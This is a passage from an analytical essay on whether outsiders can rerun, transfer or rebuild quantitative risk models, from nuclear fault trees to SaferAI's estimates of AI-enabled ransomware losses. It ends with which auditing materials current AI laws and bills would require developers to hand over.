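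Copilot added the missing pair when Rychkov and colleagues told it that one was missing. A program that follows the Open-PSA schema would still have rejected the file, because Copilot had made up tags such as `fault_tree` and `input`.

Rychkov and colleagues also asked Copilot to check the faulty tree against the description. Copilot found no error when the description said that "two out of three components" were necessary, but it found the missing pair when they changed the wording to "any two out of three".

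Copilot also described each AND gate in the corrected tree as a pair of working components, although the gates stand for pairs of failures. The mistake is easy to miss because both readings are correct for this system, which works if any two components work and fails if any two fail. For a system that needs only one of three components, the same confusion would turn a failure probability of 0.001 into 0.271. A test on a less symmetrical system is therefore more informative.

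These results are from Copilot as it was in early 2024. Rychkov and colleagues later added a note that the newest models got every example right on the first attempt.

Tests on other kinds of published research suggest that rerunning a study's code became easy for AI agents before rebuilding a study without it did. CORE-Bench, a 2024 test by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, gives an agent a paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results. Kapoor declared the test solved in December 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95%. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, asks agents to rebuild 20 machine learning papers without the original code. The best agent in the first tests scored 21%. Models have improved so much since then that this score is a poor guide to what they can do now. It still makes sense that rebuilding is harder, because the agent has to work out details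 missing from the paper as well as get code running.

If rebuilds were cheap, an auditor could order ten instead of one. If seven AI agents read a sentence as "B or C" and three as "B and C", the documentation probably needs fixing, whichever reading is right. But ten matching results from copies of the same AI model are much weaker evidence than ten from unrelated teams. Even programs that people write independently tend to share some faults, and copies of one model are likely to share many more.

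### What a match or a mismatch proves

A check provides evidence about an error only if the error would change its result. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake in its logic. A transfer would copy any such mistake, as with the mistyped AND gate earlier, so the auditor's estimate should still be 10% after a perfect match.

For a rebuild, the answer depends on the documentation. Assume that a rebuild exposes a serious mistake 80% of the time. If the documentation is poor, a rebuild of a *correct* model might also fail to match 40% of the time, because the new team has to guess. The experience of Tiwari and colleagues suggests that this is not an extravagant figure. If the documentation is good, the rate might be 5%. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the original model is wrong:

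| Check | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 10% | 10% |
| Rebuild, poor documentation | 4% | 18% |
| Rebuild, good documentation | 2% | 64% |

If a model is poorly documented and a rebuild gives a different answer, the original is still more likely to be right than wrong, but the mismatch is worth reporting as a fault in the documentation. The same mismatch is a serious warning about the model itself when the documentation is good. A match is useful in both cases, unless the team knew the original answer and stopped looking for mistakes once it got there.

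The 80% is optimistic for mistakes that appear in both the model and its documentation, such as a false claim that two events are independent. A team that works from a description of the real system rather than of the model is more likely to notice these mistakes, but its result will also differ from the original for many harmless reasons.

An auditor could measure the rate of false alarms by giving teams or agents the documentation of a model with a known answer. This requires public reference models, but Vedros and colleagues found few. They began a repository at Idaho State University, starting with a model of a generic plant rather than a real one, which covers 54 scenarios, from internal fires to earthquakes. They planned versions for both SAPHIRE and CAFTA, which would also make the model useful for testing transfers between the two programs.

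The simpler checks are still useful. A rerun takes little time, and without one an auditor can't be sure that the file is the version behind the published figure. A transfer is the best test of the engine because it keeps all the modelling choices, so the auditor can rule them out as the cause of a gap. An auditor who skips both and starts with a rebuild may spend weeks looking for a mistake in the logic when the cause is an old file or a truncation limit. For a model with a simple structure and guessed inputs, re-estimation may deserve most of the budget.

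### How close is close enough?

Analysts who convert nuclear risk models often accept a match of 90–95%, but how close the match needs to be depends on how the result will be used. Suppose a company must act if the chance of a successful attack exceeds 0.30. Its original model gives 0.29 and the converted version gives 0.302. The results are within 5% of each other, but only the second would require the company to act.

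If the limit is a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, a company might report 1 in a million and a rebuild might give 5 in a million. The rebuilt figure is five times higher but still 20 times below the limit, so even another disagreement as large as the original one between Watts Bar and Sequoyah wouldn't reverse the decision. If the company had reported 4 in 100,000, a rebuilt figure five times higher would have been twice the limit.

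The auditor should therefore accept a larger difference between the rebuilt and reported results when the result is further from the threshold. That distance should be measured from the higher of the two figures, because the reported one is in doubt. The teams' own error ranges are not a safe substitute for this margin, because those at Ispra were much too narrow.

The same principle determines how many random samples a calculation needs. If the probability is 0.24 and the limit is 0.25, it takes about 7,300 samples to put the limit two standard errors from the estimate. If the limit is 0.40, about 30 are enough.

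For reruns and transfers, the auditor needs a second, much tighter tolerance that doesn't depend on the threshold. An unexplained difference in the third digit might matter for another result even if it doesn't affect this decision. The auditor should set both tolerances before anyone sees the new figure, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever difference is found.

When the decision is between two options, the auditor has to look at individual inputs, because the size of an error doesn't by itself determine whether it changes the decision. In the attack example, halving the chance of access leaves a risk of 0.145 and closing route B leaves 0.150. If a new panel of experts raises the estimated chance of access from 0.5 to 0.8, both risks rise by 60% and halving access is still better. But if the panel lowers its estimate of route C's probability by 7%, from 0.30 to 0.28, the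 risks become 0.142 and 0.140, and closing route B is better.

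## Could an outsider recompute the AI risk models published so far?

An outsider cannot yet recompute most of the AI risk models published so far. No AI developer appears to have published a quantitative risk model together with its inputs. The most detailed public models come from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, and an outsider can check only part of one of them.

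Developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that these aren't thresholds for risk, which also depends on who attacks, what they target and how the harm comes about. A few frameworks include numbers, but these are limits with no calculation behind them, so an outsider has nothing to recompute. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*: the start-up Magic looks for a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, Meta for vulnerabilities that would take human experts a month or more to find, and xAI for events that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

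Researchers at Google DeepMind have come closer by estimating how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in a cyberattack, but that saving doesn't give the probability of an attack or the loss it would cause. Developers may have fuller models that they haven't published. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described risk modelling for frontier AI as "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries.

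### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's nine models, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the yearly economic damage from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

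To succeed, an attacker has to complete every step in a chain. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. Murray and colleagues document one model in detail, for gangs that use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They estimate these chances of success without AI:

| Step | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
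| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the valuable data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Move to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Control the malware remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Each probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the previous step. Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. With 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the yearly loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

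To estimate how AI changes these factors, SaferAI used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The calculation works as follows:

1. The team ranks each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and describes an AI system by the hardest task it can complete.
2. Experts estimate each factor on the assumption that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system that can complete every task up to that one. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between.
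3. A program fits a distribution to each set of answers. It uses a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1, for probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers it uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*. With a most likely value of *m*, its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.
4. The program picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. It repeats this many times, and the average of the products is the expected yearly loss.

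Murray and colleagues ran the models for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that could complete every task. In seven of the nine models, the expected loss was higher with the October 2025 systems than without AI. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

### What an outsider can check so far

Anyone can redo the $102 million calculation. It uses a rounded figure of $0.8 million for the damage per attack, but the itemised figure is $815,000, which makes the loss $104 million. Someone who didn't know about the rounding might waste time looking for a difference between programs.

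The published inputs also allow a more serious check, of how the ransom figure was derived. The $815,000 total loss includes $165,000 for ransom, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Murray and colleagues derived that average from a reported average payment of $106,000, which they treated as a median and scaled up by the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey. If the $106,000 was already a mean, the expected ransom falls to about $32,000 and the total loss falls by 16%.

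An outsider can check much less of the calculation with AI. "Missing" in this table means that SaferAI doesn't appear to have published the item:

| What a recomputation needs | Status |
|---|---|
| Structure and baseline inputs, ransomware model | published |
| The other eight models | summaries published, full versions promised |
| Individual experts' estimates | missing |
| Prompts and code for the simulated experts | published |
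| Fitting routine | types of distribution published, fitting rule missing |
| Number of samples | published for the ransomware results (100,000) |
| Seed | missing |
| Engine | missing; SaferAI built its own tool |
| Reference outputs | percentiles published for one model, means only as bars in charts |

In 2026, SaferAI said that its code for eliciting estimates from a language model was available and that all nine complete models would follow within months. The models don't seem to be public yet.

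The missing seed hardly matters, because if the total loss is roughly lognormal, the means of two runs of 100,000 samples should rarely differ by more than about 3%. The missing estimates matter far more, because without them or a model file, nobody outside SaferAI can do a rerun or a transfer. An outsider could rebuild the ransomware model, but would have to guess at details that affect the answer.

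The benchmark scores are also partly open to interpretation. Murray and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score as 60% in one place and 55% in another. AI systems don't always complete tasks in the expected order, so converting a score into "the hardest task" requires an approximation. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, and SaferAI ranked its tasks by combining four rankings from a language model.

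### Details that change the answer

An outsider would have to guess the fitting rule, among other things. A beta distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match three numbers exactly. For example, the step "run malicious code" has a most likely value of 50% and a range from 20% to 90%. A beta distribution that peaks at 50% is symmetrical, so if its 5th percentile is 20%, its 95th must be 80%. Matching the peak gives a mean of 0.50, while matching the two ends gives about 0.57. This choice alone changes the expected loss by 14%. Murray and colleagues describe the fit as numerical, but they don't explain in their account of the method how it weighs the three numbers.

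A PERT distribution has enough parameters to match the most likely value and both percentiles, but an outsider could easily mistake the percentiles for the minimum and maximum. The recovery cost per attack has a most likely value of $0.65 million, a 5th percentile of $0.3 million and a 95th percentile of $1.5 million. Fitting a PERT distribution to these values gives a mean of about $0.83 million. Entering the percentiles as the minimum and maximum would give $0.73 million.

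Experts also chose their own confidence levels. If an expert is 80% sure that the true value lies within a range, whoever writes the program has to choose how to divide the remaining 20% between values below and above that range.

How the program samples the experts can matter even more. Suppose expert 1 puts the chance of success at 0.2 and the number of attempts at 10, and expert 2 says 0.6 and 30. SaferAI takes both factors from the same expert, so the expected number of successful attacks is either 2 or 18, with a mean of 10. A program that samples each factor separately also combines 0.2 with 30 and 0.6 with 10. Both of these products are 6, so the mean of the four possible products is 8.

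Expert 2 gives higher figures for both factors, and sampling each factor separately removes that correlation. The gap between the two methods' results can grow with the number of factors. If one expert gives 0.4 for each of five steps and another gives 0.8, sampling one expert at a time gives a mean probability of 0.169, but sampling each step separately gives 0.078. Someone who rebuilt the model from published ranges that combine all the experts would have to sample each step separately, and might never notice the error.

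With the individual estimates, an outsider could calculate the exact expected loss without Monte Carlo sampling, which is necessary only for the range around it. SaferAI treats the factors as independent within each expert's answers, so the outsider could multiply each expert's average values together and then average the results across experts. For the nine human experts, this would take a spreadsheet with nine rows.

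Checking a recomputation against the published results also takes care. For the ransomware model with simulated experts, Murray and colleagues report the 5th percentile, mode and 95th percentile of each factor and of the total, but no means, although their main comparisons use means. With the AI systems of October 2025, the total loss has a mode of $103 million, a 5th percentile of $8.8 million and a 95th percentile of $1.75 billion.

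The $103 million and the $102 million baseline were calculated differently, so their similarity does not show that AI makes no difference. The baseline comes from multiplying the most likely values, and doing the same with AI gives about $258 million. The $103 million is lower because the mode of a skewed product can be far below the product of the modes. The modes for the nine steps multiply to 11%, while the published mode for the whole chain is 1.6%.

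The mode can even depend on the scale. A lognormal distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles as the total loss peaks at $9 million on an ordinary scale and at $124 million on a logarithmic one. An outsider should therefore compare percentiles, or ask SaferAI for the means.

### Would the model fit an exchange format?

The ransomware model has a simpler structure than a nuclear one. The attacker needs every step, so there is only one minimal cut set. The rare-event approximation, the min-cut upper bound and a binary decision diagram so all give the same answer, and most of the reasons why fault tree programs disagree don't apply.

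Open-PSA's format could represent most of the model. The steps would be basic events under an AND gate. The format has a built-in beta distribution, which ordinary arithmetic can rescale into a PERT distribution. In principle, one shared random parameter could select the expert, and conditional formulas could then use that expert's distribution for each factor.

The obstacle is the last multiplication, because Open-PSA engines are designed to calculate the probabilities and frequencies of events, not losses in dollars. An outsider would probably have to multiply by the number of attempts and the damage outside the engine, while keeping each draw matched to the right expert.

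XMLBIF can't store beta or PERT distributions, but it could preserve the mean chance of success. The network would need a variable for the expert, one for each benchmark, and a yes-or-no variable for each step. Each step's table would hold the average probabilities for each expert. An exact inference engine would then return the right mean. The file would lose the uncertainty around each estimate, and the quantities would have to go in a separate table.

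The other models may contain a further difficulty, because SaferAI sometimes splits a step into several techniques and combines them using one of three rules: AND, OR or CHOICE. Under CHOICE, any technique is sufficient, but the attacker can try only one. If two techniques work with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, OR gives 0.58. CHOICE gives 0.40 if the attacker always picks the better technique and 0.35 if the attacker picks at random. A developer who replaced CHOICE with an OR gate would overestimate the risk.

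### When the experts are language models

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware model, and nine took part. The study cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight models, the estimates with AI come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which SaferAI prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

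SaferAI ran both a human panel and a Claude panel on the ransomware model. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

Multiplying the estimates makes these gaps bigger. If the estimates for five steps are each 6% too low, the overall chance of success is 27% too low. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, the estimated loss would be too low by a factor of 37. The actual gap was smaller than this worst case, but the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could still be more than ten times Claude's.

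It isn't clear which panel was closer to the truth. One human expert, apparently without noticing, gave an estimate with AI that was three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Claude sometimes estimated less risk from an AI system that could complete harder tasks, even though the prompt specified that the system could also complete all the easier ones.

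In two models, on espionage and on ransomware against large companies, the AI systems of October 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because Claude predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly because it replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. In the recovery cost example, a symmetrical range around the same best guess of $0.65 million would lower the mean from $0.83 million to $0.65 million, a 22% fall that an exact recomputation would reproduce.

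If Anthropic changes or withdraws Claude Sonnet 4.5, outsiders can no longer repeat the elicitation, even with SaferAI's prompts and code. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Saved answers avoid both problems, so SaferAI should publish every individual answer as well as the code that produced them.

Running the prompts on a newer language model would be re-estimation, so a different result wouldn't mean that SaferAI had miscalculated. It would still be worth doing, because if changing the language model changed the estimated loss by a factor of five, five personas of the same model would have given a false impression of agreement.

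*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between simulated expert panels' estimates and the known results of three cybersecurity benchmarks. This is encouraging, but correlation doesn't detect a consistent bias, since estimates that were all 70% too low could still have a correlation of 1. Benchmark results also can't show how many gangs will take up AI, and Claude and the human experts differed most on quantities like this. At SaferAI's rate, human panels for the other eight models would cost about $80,000, which seems modest for figures that may one day inform decisions about releasing AI systems.

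### Other published models

Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network for phishing in which variables such as the AI system's command of language and the quality of email filters determine whether an employee opens a malicious email. They call the network illustrative. Their text lists kinds of evidence that could inform it but gives no probability tables.

Two outsiders who filled in the tables from the evidence Jackson and colleagues cite could get very different answers. In one study, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in an automated phishing message, and an AI filter caught 97.25% of malicious messages. An outsider who assumed that every company had such a filter would put the chance of a click at about 1.5%, while one who assumed that none did would put it at 54%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

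*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, is a newer model of the risk from worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. It divides the risk into the attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. GovAI also asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters to consider a scenario in which AI made it much easier to write the "elite exploits" that let such worms spread without any action by the user. In that scenario, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

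GovAI's summary doesn't include the individual answers or the probabilities before and after the tripling. The tripling could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, which would call for very different responses.

An older and less prominent model does better on the checklist. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, a forum post, estimates the chance that a misaligned AI system causes an existential catastrophe. Its author offers the code for download, explains the inputs and names the engine, the R package gRain. The estimate is 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. With 10,000 samples for each point in time, an outsider's result should be within about 0.04 percentage points of the published one.

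The code specifies details that the description might omit. For example, one input is a 20% probability with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the program drew it from a normal distribution, about 8% of the draws would be negative, and an outsider would need to know how the program handled them.

| | Phishing network | Worm model (summary) | Misalignment network |
|---|---|---|---|
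| Structure | illustrative | in outline | published |
| Inputs | kinds of evidence only | missing | published |
| Code and engine | missing | missing | published |
| Number of samples | – | – | published |
| Reference outputs | missing | medians, partly as ratios | published |

The misalignment network is the easiest of these models to recompute, but not necessarily the most reliable. Publishing a model's code and inputs takes far less work than finding good evidence for the inputs, and the network's author, who says AI is not their field, chose many of them from a wide range of possible values.

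### Does the detail hide the main uncertainty?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that multiplying so many narrow estimates improves the answer. Roger guesses that experts would do better if SaferAI described an AI system to them and asked directly for the yearly damage. The experts could then account for things the models leave out, such as criminals launching more attacks when attacks become more profitable, or companies spending more on defence as their losses rise.

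Roger also argues that agreement on the narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. SaferAI chose that structure itself, so the disagreement doesn't appear in the results.

The baseline model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose all the experts agree that AI doubles the chance of success from 6.4% to 12.8%. If nothing else changes, the yearly loss rises from $102 million to $205 million. If the higher profits attract twice as many gangs, it rises to $410 million. If companies instead improve their defences and reduce the chance of success to 8%, it is $128 million. The experts' answers are the same in each case, but the highest loss is 3.2 times the lowest. An outsider who recomputed SaferAI's version would get $205 million in all three cases.

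SaferAI accepts that its models are static and treat the factors as independent. It could add links between the factors, but experts would have to estimate those links too, perhaps badly. SaferAI defends its approach by reporting that experts find narrow questions easier and by citing studies in which detailed questions led to better estimates, although it concedes that these studies are old and may not apply to AI. Experts who answer one broad question may also be imagining different attacks, and a single overall estimate wouldn't show which steps are responsible for the risk.

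For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate directly the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Anyone with the individual answers could recompute these medians in seconds, but an auditor who thought 1.5% was too high would have no intermediate steps to examine.

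The detailed model is more useful for an audit because two people who disagree can find out where they differ. Roger agrees that asking experts to explain their reasoning, possibly with explicit models, makes their predictions easier to audit. It's still unclear whether the detailed model is also more accurate. SaferAI would like to ask experts both broad and detailed questions and use the broad answers to calibrate the detailed models, but it hasn't yet had the time or money.

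## What would a developer have to hand over, and do any rules require it?

SaferAI presumably still has the unpublished files that outsiders would need to rerun its ransomware model. A developer that planned for an outside check from the start could provide such files with little extra work. No rule in force in late 2026 explicitly requires developers to hand them over, although the EU's regulators could probably ask for much of the material.

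### The handover package

Vedros and colleagues propose keeping everything that supports a nuclear plant's risk figure in one Git repository. It would have folders for models, data, engines and "workflows", which specify the model, data and engine for each calculation. They note that the supporting documents are often a mix of Word files, PDFs and spreadsheets, which can cause version problems when several teams share them.

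Nobody could edit the main copy of the model directly. An analyst who wanted to change a failure probability would record the reason, edit a separate copy, ask colleagues to review it, recompute the complete model and check how much the results changed. The change would go into the main copy only after these steps. An auditor could use the record of changes to find the exact version of the model behind a published figure.

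Other standards and formats cover other parts of the package. The US standard for nuclear PRAs, published by ASME and the American Nuclear Society, calls for documenting the run as well as the model, including the truncation limit, the treatment of successful systems and evidence that the result has converged. NASA's standard for models and simulations requires analysts who report a result to decision makers to include its uncertainty and the model's limits. The most convenient package is the COMBINE archive used in systems biology, a single zip file that lists its contents and can include instructions for which simulations to run.

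For the attack example from the earlier sections, a complete package could look like this:

| Item | Attack example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model in its native format | the original program's file, plus any separate files for switches and recovery rules | rerun |
| Model in an open format | an Open-PSA or XMLBIF file | transfer |
| Inputs, unrounded, with sources | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and each expert's own answers | rebuild, re-estimation |
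| Engine | name, version and, if the licence allows, a copy | rerun |
| Settings | calculation method, truncation limit, number of samples, seed | rerun, transfer |
| Intermediate results | 0.58 for "route B or C works" | locating a mismatch |
| Reference outputs | 0.29 in total, 0.15 with route B closed, 0.145 with the chance of access halved | all checks |
| Tolerance | identical printed digits for a rerun, 0.0001 for a transfer to another exact engine | all checks |
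| Documentation | "either route is enough; the three events are independent" | rebuild |

The package includes three reference outputs because a faulty copy of the model can match the total and still give the wrong answer when someone closes a route.

If a model uses Monte Carlo sampling, the developer should also hand over a file with a few thousand of the random draws, including all the inputs and the result for each, because a seed rarely reproduces the same draws in a different program. Suppose one draw has 12 gangs, 180 attempts per gang, a 5% chance of success and $0.7 million in damage per success, for a yearly loss of $75.6 million. An auditor who puts these inputs into another program or a spreadsheet should also get $75.6 million. If every draw matches but the averages of two full runs differ, the difference comes from chance or from how one of the programs samples, not from the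 formula.

Supplying the engine itself avoids many version problems. Vedros and colleagues report that Idaho National Laboratory had built a test version of a "container" that bundles SAPHIRE's solver with everything it needs to run on another computer.

Some settings affect only how fast the software runs. In seven further runs of the large plant model described earlier, Vedros and colleagues split the work among 8 to 100 parallel threads. Every run gave the same core damage frequency and number of cut sets, while the time fell from about 13 minutes to about three. A developer could leave such settings out, but recording them is easier than proving they don't matter.

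For an AI risk model, the package should also explain where the structure came from. Murray and colleagues divide their method into six steps, each with something to hand over: the choice of scenarios, the factors in each model, the estimates without AI, the benchmarks, the experts' estimates of AI's effect, and the program that combines everything. An outsider who receives only the program and its inputs can repeat the arithmetic but can't judge why the developer chose some scenarios and left out others.

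### From rerun to partial rebuild

With this package, an auditor could work through the checks in order of difficulty:

1. Confirm that the package is complete and that its version matches the published report, and agree on the tolerances before computing anything.
2. Rerun the model in the original program with the same settings and seed.
3. Change one input at a time, still in the original program, and compare the results with the other reference outputs.
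4. Transfer the open-format file to a program with an unrelated engine. Compare the inputs first, then the intermediate results and finally the totals.
5. Rebuild part of the model from the documentation, without looking at the file.

At the first mismatch, the auditor should find the cause before going on. Otherwise the next check will show the effects of the old problem mixed with those of any new one.

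A failed rerun probably has a simple cause, such as a missing file, a newer version of the engine or a default setting that the developer forgot to record. The developer should run the same package on a clean computer. If the developer can't get the published figure either, that is an important finding.

A mismatch in a transfer takes more detective work, and this is where the intermediate results become useful. Suppose the transferred attack model gives the wrong total. Here are two possible causes:

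| | Reference | New engine adds up cut sets | Copy has 0.25 for route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route C works | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Route B or C works | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Attack succeeds | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| Attack succeeds, route B closed | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.125 |

In the first case, all the inputs match and the discrepancy first appears at the OR gate. Closing route B removes it, which suggests double counting. The auditor can conclude that the engine is approximating and that the copy is probably fine. In the second case, an input is already wrong, and closing route B doesn't remove the error.

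In a large tree, the auditor can start with a gate halfway up a path. If it matches the reference, the problem is probably above it, and if it doesn't, the problem is at that gate or below. Each comparison halves the search, so a path of 60 gates takes about six. Errors that cancel can mislead the auditor, so it's worth also checking the inputs to the suspect gate.

A full rebuild is often too expensive, so the auditor has to choose which parts to rebuild. The obvious choices are the parts that most influence the result and those that are least documented. It also makes sense to pick at least one part at random, so that the developer can't predict which parts will be rebuilt. For a simple chain of steps like SaferAI's, rebuilding the structure takes minutes, and the auditor's time is better spent rederiving a few important inputs from their original sources.

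The team doing the rebuild shouldn't see the reference outputs in advance. The developer could hand over the outputs for the rebuilt parts in an encrypted file and release the password after the auditor has submitted a result. The auditor would then know that nobody had changed the outputs in the meantime.

If the audit leads to a correction, the developer should issue a new version and the auditor should start again with a rerun. The audit report should include both the old and new figures. If the developer quietly fixes the file during the audit, readers will see a perfect match and never learn that the published number was wrong.

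### What the law requires

In AI laws, "model" means an AI model, so a "model report" describes an AI model and its risks. None of the rules below explicitly demands a quantitative *risk* model, and none explicitly gives an outsider the file:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the risk estimate be a number? | What do outsiders get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | no | the AI Office gets a description of the results |
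| California, SB 53 | enacted in 2025 | no | the public and a state office get summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | no | similar summaries; the regulator can make further rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | signed; audits start in 2028 | no | an auditor gets the materials needed to check compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | bill in Congress | no | a licensed verifier gets access to unredacted material |

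The EU comes closest to requiring this. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise to model each systemic risk with state-of-the-art methods and to estimate its probability and severity. However, the Code defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways to harm, and it accepts estimates in words, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". An outsider can't recompute such an estimate, and it could describe very different risks. Yearly chances of one in ten and one in 1,000 could both count as unlikely, but for an accident that costs €100 billion, the expected yearly losses would be €10 billion and €100 million.

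The developer has to send a report to the AI Office, the EU body responsible for these rules, normally by the time the AI model goes on the market. The report describes the results of the risk modelling. The developer can't redact this description unless national security laws require it to, but even a complete description may not contain enough information to repeat a calculation.

The Code is much stricter about evaluations, which test what an AI model can do. The developer has to provide all the relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more on request. Evaluations also have to be reproducible, and one way to show this is to give the AI Office the data, the code and details of the computing environment. Those are most of the things a developer would have to hand over for a risk model, but here they cover only the evaluation.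 A benchmark score could be reproducible even if nobody could check how it was converted into a yearly loss. The Code also requires independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, but only for evaluations. The simplest improvement would be to apply the reproducibility requirement to any risk model that produces a number.

The AI Office might be able to require the model file without waiting for an amendment. Under the Code, the report must include "any information relevant to understanding" the results, and the list that follows isn't exhaustive, so an official could reasonably argue that the model file is covered. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information.

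California's law requires less. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no probability threshold, so a developer can comply without calculating how likely the risk is.

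Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own AI models, by default every three months. They can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. Those records could help a later investigation, but the requirement covers only information redacted from published documents, so a company could delete a risk model that was never part of one.

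New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For an auditor, the most important difference may be that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it should be familiar with reviewing companies' risk models, and it might eventually ask for more than summaries.

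Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report.

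In these audits, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls them audits of AI models, which slightly overstates their scope. If the framework doesn't mention a quantitative risk model, the developer can argue that the auditor doesn't need one.

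The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a similar annual audit. It would also make the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that an AI model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This assessment is hard to make without at least rough numbers, but the bill doesn't require any.

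The bill could allow recomputation in other ways. Prospective verifiers would have to submit their proposed metrics and methods to the Commerce Department, which would also set minimum requirements for assessments. Those methods or requirements could include running the developer's risk model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms that verifiers would have access to unredacted material. The bill went to House committees on 23 July (*FRONTIER Act*, LegiScan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports on a revised version and two rival proposals, none of which had become law by early December.

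### Voluntary commitments and proposed audits

Developers' own frameworks mostly don't address the question, because they set thresholds for capabilities instead of risk. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accepts that risk thresholds measure the danger more directly, but considers them hard to implement reliably because future risks are so uncertain. An outside reviewer of a capability-based framework would mostly check whether an AI model had reached a capability, which involves no risk calculation.

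That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a single number, but it remains when a company writes "significant" instead. The Forum itself notes that developers must judge for themselves what counts as significant help to an attacker, which makes companies harder to compare. Murray and colleagues argue that a vague prediction is also much harder to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, someone can look for the mistake.

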